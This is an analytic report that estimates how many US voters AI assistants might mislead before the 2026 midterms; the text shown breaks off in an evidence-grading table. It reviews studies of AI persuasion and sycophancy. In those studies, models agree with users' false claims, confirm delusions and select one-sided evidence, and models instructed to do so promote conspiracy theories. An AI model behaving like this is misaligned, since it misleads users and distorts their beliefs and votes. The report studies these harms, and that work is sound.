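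That share is useful for estimating how many people would check an answer if it took a single click. The ratings are less useful, because someone can find a chatbot fairly credible and still not believe that ginger works better than chemotherapy. McVerry gives no effect size, and participants gave their ratings straight after one exchange. Where clicking was voluntary, the people who clicked may already have been more sceptical.

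S. Kim and colleagues (2024) did include a group without AI in an earlier experiment with medical questions. As Yazan and colleagues describe it, participants could consult other sources as well as the assistant. Searching the web made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but those with the assistant still checked less and scored lower overall than those without it. A more accurate assistant could easily reverse that result, so it is weak evidence about current products. The experiment does show that uptake can stay well above zero even when people have access to other sources.

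### How much checking helps

Suppose that a share b of people would believe a wrong answer if nobody checked, a share v check it, and a share d of those checks reveal the error. If the people who check are otherwise as trusting as everyone else, the uptake is

**u = b × (1 − v × d)**

If 80% would believe the answer, half of people check and 80% of checks succeed, u is 0.8 × (1 − 0.4), or 48%.

Fewer people probably check an AI search summary, since Pew Research Center found that people who see one click on a search result only 8% of the time. If those clicks were the only checks and the other figures stayed the same, u would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.064), or about 75%. The same wrong date would then mislead over 50% more people per reader than in the first case. The 8% is only a rough guide, since some people click for other reasons and others check later. Sceptical people also probably check more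 than trusting ones, and they were already less likely to believe the answer, so checking would prevent fewer false beliefs than the formula suggests.

The success rate d depends on what people find. A voter who looks up Michigan's registration deadline on the state's website will almost certainly get the right date. But checking a false news story can make people more likely to believe it. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online raised the probability that people rated false or misleading articles as true by 18% to 22%. In a data void, a search may find only more copies of the false story.

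### Experiments on persuasion

Much larger experiments on political opinions measure the average shift in opinion after a conversation with an assistant that researchers told to be persuasive. An ordinary assistant that repeats an outdated deadline hasn't been told to persuade anyone. The results are therefore most useful as evidence of how much an assistant designed to push a view could shift opinions.

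In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, shifted agreement by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

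The more persuasive methods tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since a Llama model told to use fabricated information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

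This means e and u may not be independent, which affects the estimate. If an operator changed a model to make it more convincing and the change raised both by 20%, the number of misled users would rise by 44% before the baseline is subtracted.

In later experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and four world champion debaters. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It seems to have come mainly from the volume of claims, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

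Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. So when people reject a false answer, they are more likely to be relying on prior knowledge or another source than on anything in the answer itself.

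The researchers also measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Persuasion can therefore affect what people do as well as what they report, though giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing a vote.

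Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested false beliefs more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Earlier work had shown that such conversations could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and the new experiments showed that they could increase it by about as much. In one experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by an average of 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it.

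Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points, while the reduction stayed at about 11. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. The GPT-4o results therefore probably overstate the effect of current assistants with similar safeguards, though refusing to promote conspiracy theories won't prevent an assistant from giving a wrong deadline by mistake.

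| Experiment | People | Average shift straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults | 9.4 points | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, opinions | 4,055, of whom 2,782 answered again later | 12.9 points among those who answered again | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Costello and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4o | 814 Americans | 11.9 points towards the theory, or 12.9 away from it | The researchers corrected false claims in the same session |
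| Same, told to be accurate | 818 Americans | 4.6 points towards the theory, or 11.0 away from it | Same |

### Points on a scale are not people

An average shift of 10 points towards believing a false claim can mean that an assistant misled none, a tenth or all of the people measured. Suppose that 100 people rate their belief in the claim from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as believing it. If everyone moves from 30 to 40, nobody becomes a believer. If ten people move from 0 to 100 and the rest do not move, there are ten new believers. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, all 100 become believers.

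To convert a shift into a share of people, an analyst needs to know where they started. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and everyone moves by D points, the share who cross the midpoint is

**Φ((m + D − 50)/s) − Φ((m − 50)/s)**

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a standard deviation of 20 and a shift of 10 points, about 19% of people cross the midpoint if the average started at 40, but only 9% if it started at 20. This matters for the conspiracy experiments, because their participants were unsure to begin with, at about 55 on average. The same shift would create far fewer believers in a group that mostly rejected the theory.

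People also differ in how far their beliefs move. In another experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. But only 7% of the people who heard arguments for the theory moved 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 16% of those who heard arguments against it. Researchers could avoid having to convert average shifts into numbers of people by publishing the share of people on each side of the midpoint before and after the conversation.

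Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) published one such share. Of the people who at first opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Using 48% as u would be a mistake, because supporting a policy is not a false belief, and some people near the midpoint would have given a different answer the second time without any persuasion.

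### How long the effect lasts

Opinion shifts seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiments, and about 14% of AI's effect remained after a median of ten months in the 2026 experiments. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The two sets of experiments used different models and participants, so an analyst shouldn't fit a precise curve to them, but extrapolating from the first month alone would probably underestimate how much of the effect lasts. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

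How long a shift in opinion lasts affects how many people are misled at a given moment. If a shift of 10 points falls to 4 after a month, the share who have crossed the midpoint falls from 19% to 7% in the example that started at 40, and from 9% to 3% in the one that started at 20. For the midterm question, a false belief counts even if it lasted only a day, so fading does not reduce that count. Fading does affect harm, because someone whose opinion shifted in early September had nine weeks to change it back before voting.

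These results may not apply to dates and places. A voter who writes the wrong deadline in a calendar will not gradually forget it, and someone who asks for a polling place on Election Day may act on the answer within the hour.

Corrections can work well when they reach people. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues followed the argument for a conspiracy theory with a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the argument. But every participant got a correction immediately, whereas an operator who finds a wrong deadline in its logs may have no way to reach the people who saw it.

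Using AI to evaluate information might also make people easier to mislead later. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real. Discussing the items with an AI system raised their accuracy by 21% during the sessions, but their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3% by the fourth week. If larger studies confirmed this, u might rise among regular users, but a sample of 67 is too small to justify changing the estimate now.

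### What changes outside the laboratory

Most people pay less attention than paid participants do. The conversations in the 2026 persuasion experiments had a median length of 14 minutes, and few voters will spend that long discussing a policy with a chatbot. A single answer has less effect than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, which implies a shift of about 7 points for the message. But inattention may make people more likely to accept a wrong date, because reading one takes a second and a person in a hurry is less likely to check it.

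Competing sources can prevent or correct a false belief. In the weeks before an election, voters may get leaflets, text messages and news reports with the correct deadline, and any of these could make them doubt an assistant's wrong answer. Users who ask about an obscure local race will see fewer corrections. During a breaking story such as the Talarico video, other sources may repeat the same falsehood and make the answer more believable.

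Low trust reduces exposure as well as uptake. Search Engine Journal reports that 45% of US adults who don't use chatbots told Pew Research Center they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information. These people rarely ask a chatbot anything, so the exposure estimate already excludes most of them. Reducing u because the general public distrusts AI would count the same distrust twice. Reducing it makes more sense for search summaries, which sceptics may see without choosing to.

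Trust also depends on whether the assistant agrees with the user. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with an assistant for a few minutes, and rated it as more trustworthy and more persuasive when it shared their opinion. Voters may therefore be more likely to believe a false claim that flatters their own side than one that offends it, and sycophancy could make this worse.

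Acting on a wrong answer sometimes exposes the mistake. A voter who believes that online registration is open until 25 October may try on the 22nd and find the form closed. That voter stops believing the wrong date but has still lost the chance to register online. If the voter instead sees the real deadline on the state's website on the 15th, there is still time to register. If an assistant wrongly tells a voter that registration is over, the voter has no reason to try and may never discover the error.

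### A range for u

The values below apply soon after a person sees a wrong answer. The first two are judgements, because no experiment here measured the share of people who believed a comparable answer. The third comes from converting the persuasion results into a share of people, using assumed starting opinions.

| Case | Central value | Range | Basis | Subtract a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
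| Procedural fact, such as a registration deadline | 50% | 25% to 75% | Judgement, guided by the quiz | Yes |
| Health claim | 30% | 10% to 60% | Judgement | Yes |
| Political opinion | 7% | 2% to 20% | Persuasion experiments plus an assumed conversion | No, the control groups have already removed it |

For a procedural fact, the 50% estimate is near the higher of the two quiz results because a voter sees only one date and usually has no strong reason to doubt it. The low end of the range assumes that 60% would believe the answer unchecked, 70% check it and 80% of checks succeed, which gives 26%. The high end assumes that 80% would believe it and only 10% check, with the same success rate, which gives 74%. AI search summaries probably belong in the upper half of the range because few people click past them.

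The range for health claims is wide because the claims differ so much. Few people would replace chemotherapy with ginger, and a doctor would probably object if they tried. A wrong interval between doses of a common painkiller is more believable, and someone at home may act on it without telling anyone. An analyst should choose a narrower range for a specific claim and state who would normally catch the error.

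For a political opinion, the top of the range is close to the 19% from a 10-point shift among people who started near the midpoint. The bottom allows for people starting further from the midpoint, the shift fading over a month, and the assistant giving a single short answer instead of having a long conversation. The central value is also a judgement, since ordinary assistants are not trying to persuade.

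A false factual claim about a candidate does not fit the political row. A voter who has never heard of a candidate for county judge may accept an invented criminal conviction as readily as a wrong date, while a loyal supporter may reject it. Until someone measures this, 10% to 60% is a reasonable range for the share of people who believe the claim, with separate values for supporters, opponents and people with no opinion of the candidate.

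## Modelling sycophancy and long conversations

Suppose a voter has heard that her county throws away mail ballots. She half doubts it, but she asks an assistant, "Aren't they just binning our ballots?", and returns to the subject several times in an evening. The formula for misled users handles this case badly because it gives every answer the same error rate e, whoever asks, and treats each question as separate. A sycophantic assistant tends to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, so the chance of a false answer depends on what she already suspects. Her next message also depends on the last answer.

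If an assistant has a 20% chance of agreeing with a user's false claim at each of three turns, and the turns are independent, it agrees all three times in 0.8% of conversations. If its chance of agreeing rises from 20% to 50% to 80% as the user grows more insistent, it agrees all three times in 8% of conversations, ten times as many. An auditor who asked the question once in a new conversation would measure only the initial 20% chance.

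The formula also leaves out people who already lean towards a false claim and become surer of it. They may be most of the people sycophancy affects, because people often raise claims they already half believe. An analyst therefore needs to track how strongly a person believes the claim from one turn to the next.

### How agreement adds up

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, can do this. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

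**new odds = old odds × P(answer if the claim is true) / P(answer if the claim is false)**

Suppose the voter gives the false claim a 30% chance of being true, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. She assumes that the assistant is three times as likely to agree with the claim if it is true as if it is false. Three agreements multiply her odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, to 11.6, which makes her 92% sure of the claim.

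But suppose the assistant actually agrees with 90% of the true claims that users put to it and 80% of the false ones. Then each agreement should multiply her odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and three agreements should bring her belief to 38%.

| Agreements so far | Her belief | Belief the answers justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 56% | 33% |
| 2 | 79% | 35% |
| 3 | 92% | 38% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 58% |

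Her arithmetic is right. Her only mistake is about the assistant, and it is an easy one to make because she sees only her own conversation and can't tell how often the assistant agrees with other people's false claims. Even 38% is generous, because it is calculated as if each agreement were a fresh judgement. If the assistant repeats its first answer to stay consistent, the later agreements give her no new evidence and she should stay at 33%.

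This assistant's disagreement is much stronger evidence than its agreement. It disagrees with 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so one disagreement should halve the user's odds that a claim is true, and it would take about six agreements to cancel that out.

The result also depends on the user's initial confidence. Under the same 3-to-1 assumption, three agreements raise confidence from 5% to 59%, but from 1% to only 21%. They also raise it from 60% to 98%, though the formula would not record this rise.

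### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers commonly collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a preference model to predict them. They then use this model's scores as the reward when training the assistant. If people like agreement even slightly more than disagreement, training can magnify that preference. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with them 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The preference model learns to score agreement a little higher, and an assistant that fully maximised the score would agree every time in such cases.

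Developers also train on other signals, so real assistants don't go this far, though OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

Users seem to reward answers that could mislead them. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users who don't know that an answer misled them have no reason to mark it down. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

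The same researchers tested whether a preference model would make this worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the answers it scored highest. The rate of problem answers changed little when the model selected from more answers, so it probably wasn't creating the behaviour, though it wasn't removing it either.

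Training on user approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may also treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or continue a conversation in the way that best fits what the user has said. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which adding a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. If sycophancy has several causes, removing user ratings from training would solve only part of the problem.

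### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers used 11,587 queries of three kinds: ordinary requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged that the writer behaved badly, and statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

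The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The results for the three sets were 48%, 51% and 47%, which average 49%. The 51% is for the Reddit set and must be a difference in percentage points, because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned, which made the human rate zero. The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so at the average rate of 47% it would have affirmed about a tenth of the full set.

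Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. People who got the sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted those models more and were more inclined to use them again.

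The live-chat experiment is the best guide to ordinary use, because people cared about the conflict and the sycophantic chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial products do. However, the comparison group talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot, so part of the gap between the groups may come from that chatbot persuading people they were wrong, rather than from flattery making the others more confident. The experiments also concern moral judgements, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people would believe a false registration deadline.

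A warm, human-sounding style made no detectable difference in these experiments, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a person. But Yazan and colleagues found that a warm chatbot led people to accept more wrong answers in a quiz. Style may matter more when people know too little about a subject to judge the content. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, so an assistant that agrees in a neutral tone could easily do more harm than one that agrees effusively.

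### Confidence without progress

Sycophancy can mislead people without any false statements. Batista and Griffiths showed this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two".

The researchers recruited 557 people to play three rounds with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. In each round, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Then the chatbot showed them another set of numbers. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions for choosing these numbers.

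| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, although very few of them found the rule. Those who saw random examples found it five times as often. A participant who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels that the guess has passed a test, but 8-10-12 also fits the true rule. Because the numbers fit the true rule, an auditor checking for false statements would have found none.

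A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate participants enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule, twice the share in the group that used the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore probably did more harm than the praise.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The gap between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. In the random group, 16% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess, which makes the two groups harder to compare. People may also defend a political belief more stubbornly than a guess about a low-stakes number puzzle.

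Batista and Griffiths also give a mathematical argument for why this happens. A user with some initial evidence d₀ states a guess, choosing each possible guess h as often as she believes it. The assistant then supplies evidence d₁ of the kind she would expect if that guess were right. She updates as if the evidence had come from the world. Averaged over users, her belief after the exchange is the same as before:

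**average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)**

Each person nevertheless becomes more and more certain that a claim is true or that it is false. Suppose 1,000 people each think a false claim has a 30% chance of being true, and each has long conversations with such an assistant. About 300 of them will end up almost sure that the claim is true, and about 700 almost sure that it is false. The average belief is still 30%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no effect, even though about 300 people who initially thought the claim was probably false now believe it.

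### Delusional spirals in ideal reasoners

Some users have come out of long conversations with extreme false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, within weeks of conversations with a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. The paper cites the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 such cases and examines whether a perfectly rational user would be safe from this kind of spiraling.

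Their model concerns one claim that is either true or false. Each round of the simulated conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as she currently believes it.
2. The assistant privately draws two pieces of evidence from the world.
3. The assistant reports one piece. With probability π it picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
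4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the assistant is impartial.

The assistant's only aim is to agree with the user in the current round. She starts out 50% sure of the false answer, and each piece of evidence favours one side by 3 to 2. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They called a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer. To reach 99%, she must receive 12 more reports for the false answer than against it.

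Spirals almost never occurred with an impartial assistant. The rate was clearly higher even when π was only 0.1, and it reached 50% when the assistant always flattered, since the user then learned nothing about the world and could end up on either side. An assistant that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer, so agreeing with the user adds a danger beyond that of false statements.

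Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the assistant could report only true evidence but still chose which piece to report. This reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. For example, a suspicious voter might hear about one real batch of mishandled ballots but nothing about all the others that officials counted correctly.

With the other remedy, the user knew the assistant might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. This lowered the rate of spirals considerably, but mild sycophancy (π between 0.1 and 0.5) still caused more of them than an impartial assistant did. Above that range the rate fell, because constant flattery is easy to spot. When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful flatterer misled informed users more often than the one that invented evidence, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

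The risk to an informed user is limited. If she starts out 50% sure and understands the assistant correctly, she can become 99% sure of a false claim in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. This is because, on the same average, she is wrong only 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. A risk of that size can still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

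The simulations show that spirals don't require irrational users, but they are poor evidence of how often spirals occur. The simulated user has no newspaper, friend or election office to consult. The researchers treat a π of 50% to 70% as realistic, based on Fanous and colleagues (2025). According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The smaller figure is probably more relevant to false claims.

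Chandra and colleagues also treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people can resist being misled. This doesn't follow for the user who trusts the assistant completely, because many people give little weight to what a chatbot says and would be harder to mislead than that user.

### How often it appears in real conversations

The largest study of real use comes from a company analysing its own logs. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. One example is Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily at this rate.

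The distortion most often came from Claude validating what users already believed, rather than making something up. In most groups of similar conversations, it grew as the conversation went on. Some users brought suspicions of surveillance, Claude replied in terms such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users built on each confirmation. The distortion was most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, which an assistant has almost no way to know.

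In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. The researchers looked for adopted beliefs in both moderate and severe cases, whereas the 0.076% figure covers only severe cases, so the ratio of the two figures (63%) is not the rate of uptake.

Both rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but it could still have rated many moderate cases as severe. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The 0.048% probably misses many people, because the researchers saw only single conversations and users rarely return to report what they did next.

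The risk also varies by subject. Claude's potential to distort beliefs, values or actions was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Conversations about elections probably fall under society and culture, but 5% is too high an estimate for false beliefs alone, because it also counts conversations in which people asked Claude to make moral judgements or decisions for them.

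In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare and difficult to measure accurately, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

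Neither study shows that the assistant was the cause. Some people among any 800 million will have psychosis or mania in a given week, and they may use ChatGPT because they are ill and awake at night. OpenAI's figure would suggest an effect only if it exceeded the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots, and even then the difference might arise because people with symptoms use chatbots more.

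Claude's users may likewise have arrived with their beliefs already formed. Those who told Claude that it had opened their eyes are stronger evidence, but some would have found the same encouragement on a web forum. Sharma and colleagues also saw the rate rise during 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but could not tell how much of the rise came from new models, changes in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the sycophantic chatbot, so their experiments can show cause, but they can't show how often people are affected in daily life.

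### Assistants that hold firm

Assistants have resisted pressure on well-known election falsehoods better than this research might suggest. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioned leading chatbots' answers. Every chatbot disputed every theory, including claims of massive voter fraud, rigged voting machines and fake ballots appearing after the polls closed.

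Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that he was surprised because he had expected the chatbots to give way. The chatbots often praised users for their patriotism and sympathised with their suspicions, but still presented the facts. AFP quotes the Brennan Center's view that such "sympathetic listeners" could help fight disinformation. Chatbots can evidently flatter users and still give a firm answer, which fits the finding that praise did less harm than one-sided examples in the number puzzle.

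These theories are old, and the web is full of material debunking them. Norden expects new allegations to reuse the same themes, which would help, but the study didn't test claims too new for anyone to have checked. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. The chatbots also often called AI-generated images real, including some they had produced themselves, and invented events to explain them. A user with a fake photograph of dumped ballots could therefore get an assistant to call the picture real even while it rejected the theory.

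De la Fuente and colleagues also found that the models they tested rarely affirmed false claims, but they asked each question only once. The Brennan Center challenged models repeatedly, so its results are better evidence about long conversations.

A conversation can weaken a false belief that someone already holds. In experiments reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. The researchers had set the model up to argue against the theory, so an ordinary assistant may not have the same effect. Costello and colleagues also showed that conversations with GPT-4o can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories when the model is set up to argue for them.

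Newer models may also do better with users in distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of answers to psychosis-related prompts that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% after an update in October 2025. OpenAI also claimed over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests of compliance with its own rules, which don't measure what users came to believe.

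### Adding sycophancy to the midterm model

An analyst can replace the single error rate with the chance, at each turn, that an assistant agrees with a false claim. The voter in the earlier example becomes 92% sure after three agreements. The table below shows how many people like her would hear three in a row.

| Chance of agreeing with the false claim | Three agreements if turns are independent | Three agreements if it always repeats its first answer |
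|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 51% | 80% |

At low rates, consistency between turns matters more than the rate. An assistant that agrees 20% of the time could convince almost nobody or a fifth of such users, and an audit of single questions can't distinguish these cases. Averages across claims are also misleading. If turns are independent, an assistant that agrees 20% of the time with every false claim agrees three times in 0.8% of conversations. One that agrees 80% of the time with a quarter of the claims and never with the rest has the same average, but agrees three times in 12.8% of conversations.

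The Brennan Center's result supports a rate close to zero for famous claims about rigged machines. Nobody has measured the rate for a new rumour about one county, so an analyst should try several values, perhaps from 5% to 50%. The number of people who bring such rumours to an assistant is also unknown.

Sycophancy probably adds little to the main midterm estimate, because someone who asks for a registration deadline usually has no date in mind for the assistant to agree with. The exception is a leading question such as "I can register until the 25th, right?" Auditors could ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong date, and weight the two error rates by how often voters ask each way. If 10% of voters' questions contain a wrong date, and the assistant gives misleading answers to 20% of those and 5% of the rest, the overall error rate is 6.5% rather than 5%.

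## Combining the figures into an estimate with its uncertainty

Multiplying the survey and audit figures for the midterms gives anywhere from 50,000 to 3.6 million misled users, depending on which defensible figure an analyst picks for each input. Reporting only a number from the middle would hide how much is unknown. It is better to give each input a range and work out which combinations are likely. The analyst then needs to allow for rare faults that reach many people at once, and to compare the result with what the same people would have believed without an assistant.

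### A first calculation

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025), 61.2 million Americans were 65 or older in 2024, which was 18.0% of the population, and 73.1 million were under 18. That implies a population of 340 million and about 267 million adults. In the October survey by Pew Research Center, 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information, and 40% of those were asking how to vote:

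**267 million × 8% × 40% = 8.5 million people**

At the audited rate of 5.9%, about 0.5 million of these people would get a misleading answer if each asked one question. If each asked three independent questions, the chance of getting at least one misleading answer would be 1 − 0.941³, or 16.7%, and the number would rise to 1.4 million.

Some of these people will not believe what they read. The central estimate of uptake for a fact such as a deadline is 50%, but a sceptic might argue that it is 10% because most voters check or already know. The table applies both rates, first to the 8% and then to the National Conference on Citizenship's figure of two in five adults.

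| Adults using AI for election information | Questions each | Get a misleading answer | Misled at 10% uptake | Misled at 50% uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 | 0.5 million | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| 8% | 3 | 1.4 million | 140,000 | 710,000 |
| 40% | 1 | 2.5 million | 250,000 | 1.3 million |
| 40% | 3 | 7.1 million | 710,000 | 3.6 million |

Switching surveys multiplies the result by five, as does using the high uptake instead of the low one. Assuming three questions instead of one multiplies it by 2.8. Counting every outdated or inaccurate answer (13.9%) instead of only the misleading ones would multiply the one-question figures by 2.4. The lower two rows also assume that people in the larger survey asked about voting rules as often as those in the smaller one, and that AI search summaries mislead as often as chatbots.

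### What the estimate leaves out

More people asked about the candidates than about how to vote. About 16 million people, or 76% of the adults using chatbots for election information, wanted to know where the candidates stand. NPR reported that 10.9% of all the answers in the October audit had a clear error or a misleading claim. If each of the 16 million asked one question, about 1.8 million got such an answer, over three times the 0.5 million for voting rules. Many of the same people were among the 71% of the group, or 15 million, who were checking things they had heard elsewhere. A good assistant could correct a rumour for these people, but might confirm it if it were sycophantic.

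People also ask assistants about government all year round. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that conversations about politics cover public institutions, state services, taxation and the courts as well as elections. In these conversations, 89.5% of requests are for information, writing or document processing, and much of this is paperwork that public programmes require. A wrong answer about a benefit form could cost someone money without appearing in any election audit.

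### Grading the evidence

Mengesha and colleagues proposed the SORT template for framing such questions, and they also grade the evidence behind each figure in four tiers. The third column below applies their tiers to the midterms.

| Tier | Method | Midterm example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | The number of US adults |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | The number of people exposed; the error rate |
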